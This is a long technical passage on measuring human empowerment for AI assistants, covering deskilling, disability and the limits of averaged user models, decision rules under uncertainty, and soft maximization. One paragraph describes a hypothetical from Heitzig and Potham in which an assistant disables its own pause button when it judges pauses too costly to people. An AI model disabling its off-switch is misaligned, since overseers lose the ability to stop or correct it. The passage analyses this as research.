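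Their definition was partly a practical choice, since privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations, which can't show a skill fading over months. The definition also makes an exception for skills that people need to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on their values. A doctor who overlooks growths when the software is off could fall under that exception. So could a pattern they found in which users asked for word-for-word romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges without learning to write their own. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so an assistant can't rely on approval to judge when to step back.

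A measure of long-term unaided power would count the loss of navigation skills, because it measures what people could do without the assistant. Say there are four parking spaces that Rosa might want. With $\zeta = 2$, her goal-attainment power is 1.36 bits while the assistant parks for her, but 0 bits if it stops working before she has learned to park. After she has tried to park 100 times herself, her power would be 1.69 bits with or without the assistant. Standard empowerment is 2 bits in all these cases, since some series of movements would always get the car into each space.

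Unaided power is a poor objective on its own. It would give an assistant no credit for driving Rosa to a hospital, and some reason to hide her GPS so that she learned to navigate by the stars. The importance of her unaided skills depends on how likely she is to have to manage without help, and how hard it would be to learn them at that point. Heitzig and Potham suggest accounting for this by having the assistant plan on the assumption that it may stop working, temporarily or permanently. They propose a failure rate per step above $1 - \gamma_r$, where $\gamma_r$ is the assistant's discount factor.

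In the parking example, that assumption can make no difference. Let $V$ be the discounted value of practicing from the start, and $V_A$ the value of letting the assistant park until it fails for good, with probability $\delta$ per attempt, after which Rosa starts to practice. Then

$$V_A = 0.8 + \gamma_r\big[(1-\delta)V_A + \delta V\big], \qquad \text{so} \qquad V_A - V = \frac{0.8 - (1-\gamma_r)V}{1 - \gamma_r(1-\delta)}.$$

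The failure rate appears only in the denominator, so it never changes which option is better. Rosa can learn just as well after the breakdown as before, so the assistant has no reason to make her start early. With $\gamma_r = 0.98$, the numerator is positive, so the assistant parks the car whatever the failure rate.

The result changes if she can't learn later, perhaps because she would be too old or have no safe place to practice. If a breakdown leaves her at 50% for good, a failure rate of about one in 770 attempts is enough to favor practice now. Heitzig and Potham's rule would set the failure rate above one in 50, so their proposal protects skills that are hard to acquire late, as long as the assistant's model includes that difficulty.

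They also suggest having the assistant assume it might become corrupted and start minimizing people's power, which should make it more wary of arrangements that leave people at its mercy. They present both ideas as additions to their measure and haven't tested either.

Dependence also affects whether people can switch the assistant off. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the assistant can disable its pause button. It usually leaves the button working, but disables it if people would press it too often or lose too much power while the assistant is paused. The more skill people lose, the more power they lose during a pause, and the stronger the assistant's reason to disable the button.

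## Disability, individual differences and the average user

An assistant with no record of what a person can do has to start from a model of other people, usually some kind of average. An average can describe a population well and still be wrong about everyone in it. The errors are often largest for disabled people, who may be far from the average and are often missing from the data used to calculate it.

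### Two people and their average

In the earlier example of a screen with eight small buttons, the steady user misses 5% of the time and the unsteady user 60%. They can convey 2.57 and 0.34 bits per press, an average of 1.46. An assistant that pools their presses models them as one user who misses 32.5% of the time and can convey 1.18 bits per press. This estimate is 1.4 bits too low for the steady user, 0.8 bits too high for the unsteady user, and below their average.

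The general reason is that, for a fixed distribution of intentions, mutual information is convex in the channel. Let $T$ record which person is pressing. If both are equally likely to want each button, $T$ is independent of the intention $W$, and so

$$I(W;A \mid T) = I(W;A,T) = I(W;A) + I(W;T \mid A) \ge I(W;A).$$

The left side is the average of the two people's information, and $I(W;A)$ is the imaginary user's information. The difference, 0.28 bits here, is how much knowing who pressed a button helps work out what they meant. Capacity is the maximum of this information over all distributions of intentions. A maximum of convex functions is also convex, so the capacity of the averaged channel can't exceed the average of the separate capacities.

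For goal-attainment power with $\zeta = 2$, averaging overstates the total instead. The two people have 2.85 and 0.36 bits, an average of 1.60, but the imaginary user has 1.87, because power here grows with the logarithm of the success rate, which is concave. If people differ in which goals they can reach, averaging can understate the total. Say one resident of Rosa's building uses a wheelchair and reaches only the lower four buttons in the lift, while another can't bend and reaches only the upper four. Each has 2 bits. Their average reaches every button half the time and has 1 bit, which underrates both of them and hides the fact that the height of the panel is the problem. No fixed correction to the average would work in both cases.

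Using the average also leads to bad decisions. Two large buttons would give each of the first two people 0.86 bits. The imaginary user does better with the small ones, so the assistant gives small buttons to everyone, and the unsteady person gets 0.34 bits. The assistant would choose large buttons only if the average error rate with small ones were above about 41%, which would require about two thirds of users to be unsteady. If 2% of users are unsteady, the pooled error rate is 6.1% and the estimate is 2.50 bits. That is within a tenth of a bit of the truth for the other 98%, so a test that reported average accuracy would find little wrong.

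### Abilities missing from the list

An average can't include an ability that nobody recorded. Suppose a resident can't move his arms but can say the floor numbers clearly. If the assistant's list of user actions contains only touches, it estimates his empowerment at 0 bits, although a microphone in the lift would raise it to 3. It also estimates no benefit from installing the microphone, because speaking isn't on the list. The same error affects people who control devices with their gaze or a single switch.

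*Ability-Based Design* (Wobbrock, Kane and colleagues, 2011) describes several systems designed around an overlooked ability. VoiceDraw let people move a paintbrush across a screen by making continuous vowel sounds, which suit drawing better than spoken commands. Slide Rule let blind people use a touchscreen by reading out whatever was under one finger. They could then select the item by tapping anywhere on the screen with a second finger.

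Sometimes a model omits another way a person can perform the same action. One man with cerebral palsy missed 66.7% of targets when he tapped them with a stylus. When he could press the stylus against the raised edge of the screen, slide it along to the target and lift it, he missed 13.3% and was 48.5% faster. An assistant that had seen only his taps would have concluded that he needed far fewer and larger buttons.

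Even a clinical assessment can miss a usable ability. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* describes a man who used a robot at home 19 years after a neck injury. His paralysis below the injury was clinically complete, but his forearm muscles still produced electrical signals when he tried to move his hands. He attempted 23 gestures, and the researchers chose five, including rest, that a program could tell apart.

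The program recognized his left hand's gestures 90.9% of the time but his right hand's only 76.6%, so the researchers reduced the right hand's set to three gestures, and accuracy rose to 98.0%. If mistakes fall evenly on the other gestures, that change raised the right hand's information from 1.07 to 1.42 bits per gesture. Standard empowerment would have fallen from 2.32 bits to 1.58. A second man with a neck injury, whose paralysis was less severe, could produce up to ten recognizable gestures. A gesture set designed for the average of the two men would have had too many gestures for the first and fewer than the second could use.

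### The same resource, different capabilities

In Amartya Sen's capability approach, a conversion factor is the degree to which a person can turn a resource into something they can do or be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) uses a bicycle as an example. How much mobility someone gets from it depends on personal factors, such as their physical condition and whether they ever learned to ride, social factors, such as whether women may ride in public, and environmental factors, such as whether there are decent roads.

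Personal factors belong in the person link and environmental factors mostly in the world link. Social factors are easier to leave out, because a list of actions and their physical results can include a working bicycle and a fit rider without including the social norms that keep that person from riding. Heitzig and Potham's default policy can include social norms, but only if the modeler adds them.

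The environment can limit even a device made for disabled people. A robot arm mounted on a wheelchair can work only where the wheelchair can go, so it is less useful in a house with steps. *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that can reach places a wheelchair can't. The robot performed about as well as wheelchair-mounted arms in a 2024 race for assistance robots, and later helped its operator with everyday tasks in a home.

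In a 1979 lecture, Sen compared two people with equal resources, one of whom is disabled. The disabled person can do less with the same resources and also has to spend some of them on things like a wheelchair. Mahal (2024) calls this second burden the "conversion handicap" and separates it from the "earnings handicap" of lower income. *Estimating the extra costs of disability* puts the extra costs at about 44% of income for European households in which an adult aged 50 or over reports a disability that affects work, and at 30% for households in which an adult receives disability benefits. An assistant that used money to measure what people can do would therefore overestimate what many disabled people can do. Correcting for this with the 44% figure could still be quite wrong for a particular household, because that figure is also an average.

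Accurate models of each person don't determine how to share a resource. Suppose the steady and unsteady users share a lift whose screen can have only one layout. Small buttons give them 2.92 bits in total and large ones give 1.72. An assistant that maximized the total would choose small buttons even if it knew both error rates exactly, and the unsteady user, who is less able to turn the screen into control, would get 0.34 bits. Sen similarly objected that utilitarianism, by maximizing total satisfaction, can direct resources away from a disabled person. If the screen could change for each passenger, the unsteady user would get 0.86 bits and the steady one would lose nothing.

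### Interfaces fitted to one person

In ability-based design, an approach from Wobbrock and colleagues, designers start with what a particular person can do. Two of its seven principles are compulsory: designers should focus on ability rather than disability, and they should respond to poor performance by changing the system, not the user. The second makes sense when the cause is a tremor, which practice may not reduce. But it would lead designers to give Rosa a car that parks itself rather than let her learn to park.

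The most developed example is SUPPLE, a program that generates a separate interface for each user. It gives each person a short test of pointing, clicking, dragging and choosing from lists, and uses the results to predict their movement times. Fitts's law did not always predict the movement times of users with motor impairments well, so SUPPLE chooses predictors separately for each person. It then searches possible layouts for the one with the shortest predicted movement time.

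For a person with cerebral palsy, SUPPLE produced large targets that were far apart and spread over several tabs. For a person with muscular dystrophy, it produced small targets close together with no tabs. SUPPLE was not given either diagnosis. A model of "users with motor impairments" that averaged these two people would have obscured that the first had trouble hitting small targets and the second had trouble moving far.

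*Automatically generating user interfaces*, by Gajos, Wobbrock and Weld, reports an early test in which one woman used a generated interface to complete tasks that she couldn't do with the standard one. The other participants saved 20% of their time on average, but individual results ranged from 3% slower to 43% faster. That average excludes the woman, who gained the most, because she had no completion time on the standard interface to compare with.

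*Improving the performance of motor-impaired users with automatically-generated, ability-based interfaces* (2008) is a later evaluation of SUPPLE. Wobbrock and colleagues report that people with motor impairments were 28% faster, 73% more accurate and significantly more satisfied with SUPPLE's interfaces than with the manufacturers' defaults. This is good evidence that a short test can be worth the effort. It doesn't show that SUPPLE maximizes anyone's control, since the program minimizes movement time and leaves out errors and the time people spend searching the screen.

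Ability-based design also lacked a definition of ability. *Characterizing “Motor Ability” for Ability-Based Design* (2024) calls the concept "surprisingly elusive" and reviews ways to measure it. An empowerment estimate can define a person's ability as her goal-conditioned policy, but measuring that policy is still difficult.

### Who takes part in robot studies

Many robots for disabled people are trained or tested on non-disabled people. All ten participants in *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020) were able-bodied. According to the paper, its intended users would probably give noisier joystick commands but become more skilled, since they would use the robot every day. Such results could therefore overestimate disabled users' precision and underestimate their expertise. *SARI* (2022) reports two studies with non-disabled people and a pilot with one disabled adult.

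Another way to fill the gap is to imitate disability. In *GRACE*, Liu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a program to predict which arm positions a person can reach, using scores that occupational therapists already record. Their data came from 11 people aged 20 to 30 who wore resistance bands that restricted one arm. Each went through up to four conditions, one without bands, which gave 43 "users". An occupational therapist confirmed that the restrictions closely resembled those of people who receive care. But the participants hadn't had years to find other ways of reaching things, as many disabled people have.

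The program's predictions for new people and for a new condition were better than those of a model that ignored the scores. But within a single condition, Liu and colleagues found no evidence that the program could distinguish one person from another. Replacing one average with several helps when conditions differ greatly, but Wobbrock and colleagues point out that abilities vary widely even among people with the same condition.

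GRACE also found that in simulated care tasks, such as dressing and handing over objects, optimistic predictions of reach let people do more for themselves but made the tasks fail more often, while cautious predictions did the opposite. In a test with a real robot and five of the original participants, handovers based on GRACE succeeded more often than those based on a reach of 30 cm from a resting position for everyone. They also gave people a stronger sense of using their own abilities than handovers based on a 10 cm reach.

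Differences between individuals make averages from studies with disabled participants hard to interpret. Goldau, Pascher and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, had 24 people with limited arm movement control a robot with one of three input devices. Success rates over the 81 trials were high with every device. Goldau and colleagues relied mainly on what participants told them, because such varied abilities make statistical comparisons unreliable. Nejati Javaremi (2020), in *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*, compared eight people with spinal cord injuries and 12 without. Measures of how they controlled the arm differed between the groups and depended on the interface, so a correction learned on one device may not suit another.

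Preferences vary too. In *Evaluating Customization of Remote Tele-operation Interfaces for Assistive Robots* (2023), ten people with motor impairments could choose how the controls for driving a robot appeared on screen. They split 44% to 56% between two displays, so a default chosen by majority vote would have given nearly half of them the display they didn't want.

Systems often personalize their help by monitoring the user's performance. According to *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a system can take over more when the user is slow or gives erratic commands, and hand back control when she seems skilled. This goes wrong if "slow" means slower than the average user. Someone who uses a single switch may take a minute to do exactly what she intended, and extra help would take control away from her.

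Robots can also learn from what users tell them. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) uses natural-language feedback from people with paralysis to set a robot's speed, its distance from them and how often it notifies them. Participants had to know English, be able to watch videos on a screen and feel comfortable giving feedback in speech, text or some other accessible form. The method is designed to demand little of people, but it still leaves out those who can't meet such conditions. Data from people who can take part is also scarce. The researchers who worked with the two men with neck injuries plan to release their recordings as the first open dataset of muscle signals from users with quadriplegia.

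### Inferring the limits of one person's memory

Some differences between people, such as how quickly they forget, are harder to see than reach or tremor. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) try to infer how quickly a person forgets from her actions.

Their test is a simulated maze shaped like a T. An object in a room at the bottom shows which of the two arms at the top leads to the reward. At every step, each sighting the user remembers disappears with probability $\theta$. When $\theta = 0.4$, the memory of a single look lasts three steps only $0.6^3 = 22\%$ of the time. The user does her best given what she remembers:

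- With perfect memory ($\theta = 0$), she looks once and goes straight to the right arm.
- At $\theta = 0.4$, she looks for longer, so that at least one sighting is likely to last.
- At $\theta = 0.7$, she sets off, forgets and goes back to look again.
- At $\theta = 1$, she doesn't look at all and guesses.

The assistant starts with 11 equally likely values of $\theta$. For each value, it simulates many things the user might remember at that moment and calculates how likely her next action would be. Values that predict her actions well gain weight:

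$$p(\theta \mid a_{1:t}) \propto p(\theta \mid a_{1:t-1})\; p(a_t \mid \theta, a_{1:t-1}).$$

(The formula omits her observations, which the assistant also knows.) The average error in the estimate fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78. The estimate didn't always improve steadily. When the true value was 0.4, the assistant also considered 0.6 plausible for a while, because different limits can lead to similar actions.

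In a second experiment, the assistant used the estimate to choose how to help. It could do nothing, remind the user of what she had seen (for a small penalty), or tell her which way to go (for a larger one). It learned to leave users alone when $\theta$ was 0.3 or less. It gave moderately forgetful users many more reminders, usually just before the turn. When $\theta$ was 0.9 or more, it mostly gave directions, since users would forget a reminder before they could act on it. An assistant that assumed average forgetfulness would have reminded everyone, including people who remembered well and people who would forget the reminder at once.

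Zhu and colleagues tested all this only in simulation, with users who forgot in exactly the way the assistant assumed and an assistant that knew the maze, the goal and the form of the memory model. They acknowledge that real memory is probably more complicated. A real person may go back to look again out of caution, or never look because they don't care about the reward. The maze contained only one thing a user could want, so the assistant never had to distinguish forgetfulness from indifference.

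### Good hours and bad hours

The two people at the start of this section could be the same person at different times of day. Suppose Rosa takes medication that steadies her hands for half the day. She misses 5% of the small buttons while it works and 60% after it wears off. If the assistant tests her only once, while the medication is working, it will overestimate her ability after it wears off. If it averages all her presses, it will underestimate her ability while the medication works and overestimate it afterward.

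An assistant that could tell her good hours from her bad ones would show small buttons in good hours and large ones in bad hours. She would have 1.72 bits on average, compared with 1.46 if the buttons were small all day. But a screen that keeps changing is harder to learn. If the changes raised her error rate in good hours from 5% to more than about 13%, she would be better off with small buttons all day.

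The home trial of the muscle-controlled robot shows how much can vary within days. One day, after a night without sleep, the user appeared to miss several cues to make a gesture. The researchers retrained the recognition program about twice a day, most often because a sleeve had slipped or its contact with his skin had changed. Software would register both kinds of problem as poorer recognition, but only rest would help with the lack of sleep.

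Some adjustments work without identifying the cause of a user's difficulty. The Angle Mouse, another system that Wobbrock and colleagues describe, slows the cursor when its direction changes erratically, as it often does when someone with a motor impairment makes fine corrections. Slowing the cursor in effect makes the target larger. People with motor impairments gained over 10% on a combined measure of speed and accuracy. Other users were unaffected because their movements rarely triggered the slowdown.

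Gloves, cold, glare and heavy bags reduce what people can do with a phone, whether or not they are disabled. Wobbrock and colleagues also tried enlarging text and buttons whenever a person was walking, which left fewer items on the screen and required more scrolling. The results were mixed, and some improvements were minimal.

### What measuring a person can cost her

Tracking such changes means measuring people often, which burdens them. *Giving Sense to Inputs* (2025) dropped time limits and full questionnaires from its sessions with three wheelchair users because questionnaires can be tiring and complicated. A long test can also exhaust people, making them look less able than they were at the start.

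Measuring people during ordinary use avoids the test but raises a privacy problem. Wobbrock and colleagues cite a program that used mouse movements to distinguish young users, older users and users with Parkinson's disease with over 90% accuracy. The data an assistant needs to choose a button size could therefore reveal an illness that someone has not told her employer about. Wrong labels also do harm. If such a program were right 90% of the time both for people with the disease and for people without it, and one user in 100 had it, only about one in 12 of the people it flagged would have the disease.

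Visible aids can also mark someone as disabled. Wobbrock and colleagues report that people may not want to be seen using special equipment, and that keyguards, which are plastic guards fitted over keyboards, can be unpopular for this reason. They cite research from 2000 in which no more than 60% of people who said they needed access technology used it, though cost and complexity are also barriers. Stigma is a social conversion factor. If Rosa won't use a keyguard in front of her colleagues, an assistant that assumes she will use one will overestimate what she can do at work. Software that quietly corrects for a tremor draws less attention, but users who don't know about the correction can't object to it. Ability-based design therefore recommends letting people inspect, override and undo changes.

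An assistant often needs much less than a full profile of the user. To choose between the two button layouts, it needs only a rough error rate, so it could estimate Rosa's on her own device, keep the chosen layout and delete the record of her presses. It could also let her decide after trying both layouts. Participants in several of the projects that Wobbrock and colleagues describe doubted that they could use ordinary mice and keyboards at all, and many were delighted when new software let them.

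## Decisions when a person's capabilities are uncertain

Suppose a new resident moves into Rosa's building, and the assistant must choose her lift screen before seeing her press anything. The options are again eight small buttons or two large ones, and her hands may be steady or unsteady. The table below gives the bits she could convey per press in each case. The assistant has two capability models but can show only one layout, so it needs a rule for choosing when the best layout differs between the models.

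### Worst case, average and regret

| Layout | If she is steady | If she is unsteady | Worst case | Average, if both are equally likely | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small buttons | 2.57 bits | 0.34 bits | 0.34 bits | 1.46 bits | 0.52 bits |
| Two large buttons | 0.86 bits | 0.86 bits | 0.86 bits | 0.86 bits | 1.71 bits |

Under the worst-case rule, the assistant judges each layout by its lowest value, so it chooses the large buttons. If it averages instead, it needs the probability $q$ that she is steady, and it chooses the small buttons when

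$$2.57q + 0.34(1-q) > 0.86, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q > \frac{0.52}{2.23} \approx 23\%.$$

The regret of a layout is the number of bits she loses compared with the best layout for her. She could lose 1.71 bits with large buttons and at most 0.52 with small ones, so an assistant that minimizes the greatest regret chooses the small buttons.

The worst-case rule guarantees every user 0.86 bits, but it gives steady users less than they could otherwise have. Averaging leaves an unsteady user with 0.34 bits unless the assistant is at least 77% sure that she is unsteady. The regret rule is even harsher on unsteady users because it ignores probabilities. Even if the assistant were 99% sure that a user was unsteady, it would show her the small buttons, because a steady user would lose more from the wrong choice. Averaging and the regret rule both favor people who can turn extra options into control,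 which was Sen's objection to maximizing totals.

Regret also depends on options that the assistant doesn't choose. Suppose the screen has a voice-only mode that would give the unsteady user 2.8 bits but the steady user, whose speech is unclear, only 0.2. The greatest regret is now 2.46 bits for small buttons, 1.94 for large ones and 2.37 for voice. Adding the voice mode makes the assistant switch from small buttons to large ones, even though it doesn't choose voice.

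Some rules fall between averaging and the worst case. Heitzig and Potham make their measure of long-term power averse to uncertainty by averaging $2^{-kI}$ instead of the power $I$, where $k$ combines several of their parameters. They apply this to chance events, but an assistant could also apply it to uncertainty about whom it is helping. With the button values in place of $I$, the assistant would need to be 38% sure that she was steady if $k = 1$, and 97% sure if $k = 10$. As $k$ grows, the rule approaches the worst case. Data on users' hands cannot settle the choice of $k$, because it is a value judgment about how much control steady users should give up to protect unsteady ones.

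### Why planning for the worst case restricts nearly everyone

Under the worst-case rule, a single model can determine the layout for the whole building. If the set includes a model of someone who misses more than about 41% of the small buttons, everyone gets the large ones. If one resident in 100 is unsteady, the large buttons give that resident 0.52 bits more and the other 99 residents 1.71 bits less each.

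The restrictions also accumulate. Suppose the assistant makes ten decisions of this kind, on matters such as button size, menu length and time limits, and 5% of people need the restricted version in each case. Everyone then gets all ten restrictions. If the needs are independent, 60% of people need none of them, and only about one person in ten trillion needs all ten.

If the set also includes someone whose presses are random on every layout, every layout has a worst case of zero, and the rule gives the assistant no reason to prefer one over another.

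*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) considers a related problem for robots that infer what the people and machines around them will do. If the inference is usually accurate but fails in a few kinds of situation, a standard statistical method can certify the robot as safe only by shrinking its permitted region everywhere, including where it could have moved safely. The paper proposes verifying safety and inference together, which leaves a larger permitted region. An assistant could likewise restrict people only in the situations where its model of them is unreliable.

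Worst-case planning makes more sense when a mistake could injure someone, because an empowerment score in bits per press doesn't include injuries such as a broken hip, which nobody can undo.

### Updating the model during use

The assistant doesn't have to remain uncertain, because every action gives it some evidence. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) shows how a robot can use such evidence within seconds. The robot is a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, that has to cross a room without hitting a person walking through it.

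The drone assumes that she is walking to a known place and chooses her steps by the Boltzmann rule. The value $Q$ of a step is minus the length of the step and minus the distance that would then remain. The drone keeps a belief $b(\beta)$ over about ten values of $\beta$. After seeing her take step $u$ from position $x$, it updates each one by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) = \frac{P(u \mid x, \beta)\, b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'} P(u \mid x, \beta')\, b(\beta')}.$$

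It then predicts where she might be at each future moment, weighting the predictions by its belief, and rejects any path with more than a 1% estimated chance of collision at some point along it.

Suppose $\beta$ is either 10 or 0.05, and we consider both equally likely at first. A person heading for a distant goal takes one-meter steps, each in one of eight directions. With $\beta = 10$, she steps straight toward the goal 90% of the time and almost never at a right angle to it. With $\beta = 0.05$, she chooses each direction about one time in eight.

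| What she does | Belief in $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| One step straight ahead | 87% |
| Three steps straight ahead | 99.7% |
| Then one step sideways | 10% |
| Then two more steps straight ahead | 83% |

After the sideways step, the predicted positions spread out and the drone leaves her more room. When she walks straight again, its predictions narrow.

This works only if old evidence gradually counts for less. Otherwise, after ten straight steps, the drone would assign $\beta = 10$ such a high probability that it would stay above 99.99% even after a sideways step. Between observations, Fisac and colleagues therefore let the drone's belief drift back toward equal weights.

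They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone, comparing the updated $\beta$ with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, the three versions did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the updating version almost always kept a safe distance, while both fixed versions came closer to the person and took longer to arrive. When people headed for a goal missing from the drone's list of goals, all three kept similar distances, but the updating version was several seconds faster.

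### A low β may be the model's fault

Someone who walks around spilled coffee is behaving sensibly. Her $\beta$ falls only because the drone's model doesn't include the spill, so Fisac and colleagues interpret $\beta$ as confidence in the model, not as a measure of her rationality. The distinction hardly matters for the drone's decision, since it should keep its distance in either case.

This uncertainty matters when an assistant decides which options to offer. If the estimate of $\beta$ falls from 3 to 1, the menu rule cuts Rosa's lunch choices from 19 dishes to two, even though the estimate may have fallen only because she was ordering for a guest. She would then lose options because the assistant didn't understand her goals, and with only two dishes left, she could hardly show that it was wrong. A sudden fall in the estimate is therefore a better reason to ask a question than to shorten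 the menu.

Fisac and colleagues also describe a partial remedy, which is to infer the goal and $\beta$ together. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, made this much faster by simulating thousands of possible walks in parallel on a graphics processor. They could update predictions for one person about 125 times a second. They tested a real robot among up to five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 meters. At first the robot was too cautious, because the predicted positions filled most of the free space. They corrected this by ruling out sudden fast movement for anyone who was standing still. They attribute some near misses to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and the people. People also often changed course in response to the robot, which complicated the predictions.

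*Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) replaces $\beta$ with a yes-or-no variable for whether a person is taking care to avoid danger from the robot, learned from her actions. The "no" category covers both people who haven't noticed the robot and people who have noticed it but won't make way. A robot can avoid both in the same way, but a warning would help only those who haven't noticed it.

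*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) uses a small set of complete models of human behavior. The simplest model represents a person who ignores the robot. The next represents a person who responds to a robot designed for the first, and so on up to five levels. The robot compares the shared system's motion with each model's predictions, adds up the errors with less weight on older ones, and converts the totals into a probability for each model. It then chooses the action with the best expected result across all the models. In simulation, this gave better results than acting on the most likely model alone.

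In the button example, if the assistant is 40% sure that the resident is steady, the unsteady model is more likely, and acting on that model alone means choosing large buttons. Averaging over both models favors small buttons, because 40% is well above the break-even probability of 23%. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues tested only simulated people, and they acknowledge that their method can't identify behavior outside its set of five models. If someone resembles none of the five, the method will still assign the models probabilities that add up to 100%.

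### When a test is worth its cost

Watching someone use the lift doesn't show which button she meant to press. A short test does, because the assistant names the target. Suppose it is 50% sure that the new resident is steady, so it would otherwise show her small buttons and expect 1.46 bits per press. If it knew for certain, it could give her the right layout and expect

$$0.5 \times 2.57 + 0.5 \times 0.86 = 1.72 \text{ bits}.$$

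Certainty is therefore worth 0.26 bits per press.

The assistant could first ask her to press five named small buttons, then show her the large ones if she misses two or more. A steady user passes this test 98% of the time and an unsteady one 9% of the time. The test raises the expected value to 1.67 bits, which captures most of the benefit of knowing for certain whether she is steady. If a test press takes as long as an ordinary one, the five test presses use up time worth about 7.3 bits. Each later press gains 0.22 bits, so the test makes up for that loss after 34 presses. A resident makes that many in a few weeks of riding the lift, but a visitor never will.

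A test is most useful when the assistant is nearly indifferent between the layouts. At 23%, certainty would add 0.40 bits per press. If the assistant is 98% sure that she is steady, it would take three misses out of five to change its choice, and the same test would be worthwhile only after about 2,400 later presses. The assistant would do better to offer a test only if she seems to be struggling.

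Asking her is easier, but it helps only if her answer can change the decision. If people describe their own hands correctly 90% of the time, one question adds 0.15 bits per press. If they are right only 70% of the time, it adds nothing, because the assistant should show small buttons even to someone who says she can't use them. Asking starts to help at an accuracy of about 77%. This calculation counts only the information she provides, but she may also reasonably want a say in how the screen looks.

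### Trying options before removing any

The assistant could let her try each layout and pick one. Over five presses on the large buttons, a steady user would lose 8.6 bits compared with keeping the small buttons, while an unsteady user would gain 2.6 bits. If she then chooses the layout that suits her, the benefit of that choice makes up for the average loss from the trial after 12 more presses.

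Starting with the large buttons and watching is much worse, because everyone misses those 2% of the time. Steady and unsteady users look the same, so an assistant that follows the worst-case rule can underrate someone indefinitely, however much data it collects. With small buttons, the assistant's mistakes show up as misses, corrections and complaints.

Even when removing options is the better choice for now, the assistant should keep a way to restore them. Suppose it is only 20% sure that the person is steady. Averaging then favors large buttons by 0.07 bits per press. But if it removes the small buttons permanently, it loses the chance to discover that she is steady, which would be worth 0.34 bits per press. Heitzig and Potham make a similar point about irreversible commands. Carrying one out takes away the person's power to change her mind, so a delay lets her keep that power longer.

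Sometimes the assistant doesn't have to remove any options. With two large buttons, an unsteady user can pick any of the eight floors in three presses. The first press chooses the upper or lower half of the building, and the next two each halve the remaining floors. She gets the right floor $0.98^3 \approx 94\%$ of the time, compared with 40% on the small buttons. Restricting her to two buttons then adds two presses per trip instead of removing six floors.

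### Soft maximization

These rules all assume that the set of models includes one that is roughly right. Soft maximization gives Heitzig and Potham's assistant some protection against models that are wrong in ways it hasn't considered. The assistant chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\pi_r(a) \propto 2^{\beta_r Q_r(a)},$$

where $Q_r(a)$ is its estimate, in bits, of long-term human power after the action, and $\beta_r$ sets how strongly it favors high scores. With $\beta_r = 5$, an action that looks one bit better is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham want $\beta_r$ to balance two risks: taking actions that the measure correctly shows to be disempowering, and taking actions that only seem empowering. The second can happen because the model is wrong or because the measure leaves out some aspect of power. In the 2025 version of the theory, they add that some randomness lets the assistant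 explore and improve its model.

Suppose the assistant can arrange Rosa's flat in ten ways. It correctly estimates that nine of them give her 2 bits each. It estimates 2.5 bits for the tenth, which would actually give her none. An assistant that always maximizes would choose the tenth. An assistant with $\beta_r = 5$ chooses it 39% of the time, so Rosa has 1.23 bits on average, and with $\beta_r = 1$ she has 1.73. If the estimate of 2.5 were correct, Rosa would average 0.3 bits less with $\beta_r = 5$, and 0.4 bits less with $\beta_r = 1$, than with an assistant that always maximizes.

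Randomizing by soft maximization is a crude hedge, however, and is useful only because the assistant doesn't know how often such estimates turn out to be worthless. If it knew, it should always choose the tenth arrangement when the rate was below 20% and never when it was above.

It gives little protection against a confident mistake about the person. An assistant that is sure an unsteady user is steady scores the small buttons at 2.57 bits and the large ones at 0.86, so with $\beta_r = 5$ it shows her the large ones less than 1% of the time. It also doesn't help when most of the alternatives are bad. In the earlier example with 100 new arrangements of the flat, all worse than the present one, the same assistant would leave the flat alone only 1% or 2% of the time. The risk also grows with repetition. An assistant with a 39% chance of making an irreversible mistake at each of ten opportunities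 will almost certainly make it.

Heitzig and Potham tried $\beta_r = 5$ in a small simulated world where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and step aside. This is evidence that a soft maximizer can still be useful. The experiment didn't test what happens when the robot's model of the person is wrong.

Another suggestion is to use power as a constraint. The assistant would pursue some other aim, such as helping with a person's current task, but only through actions that it didn't expect to reduce human power in the long run. It would gain nothing by pushing an estimate far above the threshold, so it would have less reason to seek out the model's most optimistic errors. But an overestimate could still let a harmful action through.

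### Checking the result from logs

After choosing a layout, the assistant can check how well it works for people. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a satisfaction floor, which compares how often people reach the goals they pursue with how often they would reach them by chance. This floor is a lower bound on goal revelation, which is how much can be learned from events about what the person wanted.

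Take $N$ possible goals, each equally likely. Let $\bar P$ be the share of attempts in which the person achieves the goal she was pursuing, and let $\bar K$ be the average number of goals that an attempt achieves, whether she was pursuing them or not. A goal picked at random would then be met with probability $\bar K/N$, and

$$I(G;\xi) \;\ge\; \bar P \log_2 \frac{\bar P}{\bar K/N} + (1-\bar P)\log_2\frac{1-\bar P}{1-\bar K/N}.$$

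Every lift ride ends at exactly one of eight floors, so $\bar K = 1$ and the chance rate is one in eight. If a resident reaches the floor she wanted on 95% of rides, the floor of the bound is 2.57 bits. If she reaches it on 40% of rides, it is 0.34. These are the steady and unsteady users' values from the start of the section, recovered without a model of anyone's hands. (The match is exact because their misses fall evenly on the other buttons. With other patterns of misses, the bound can be lower than the true figure.)

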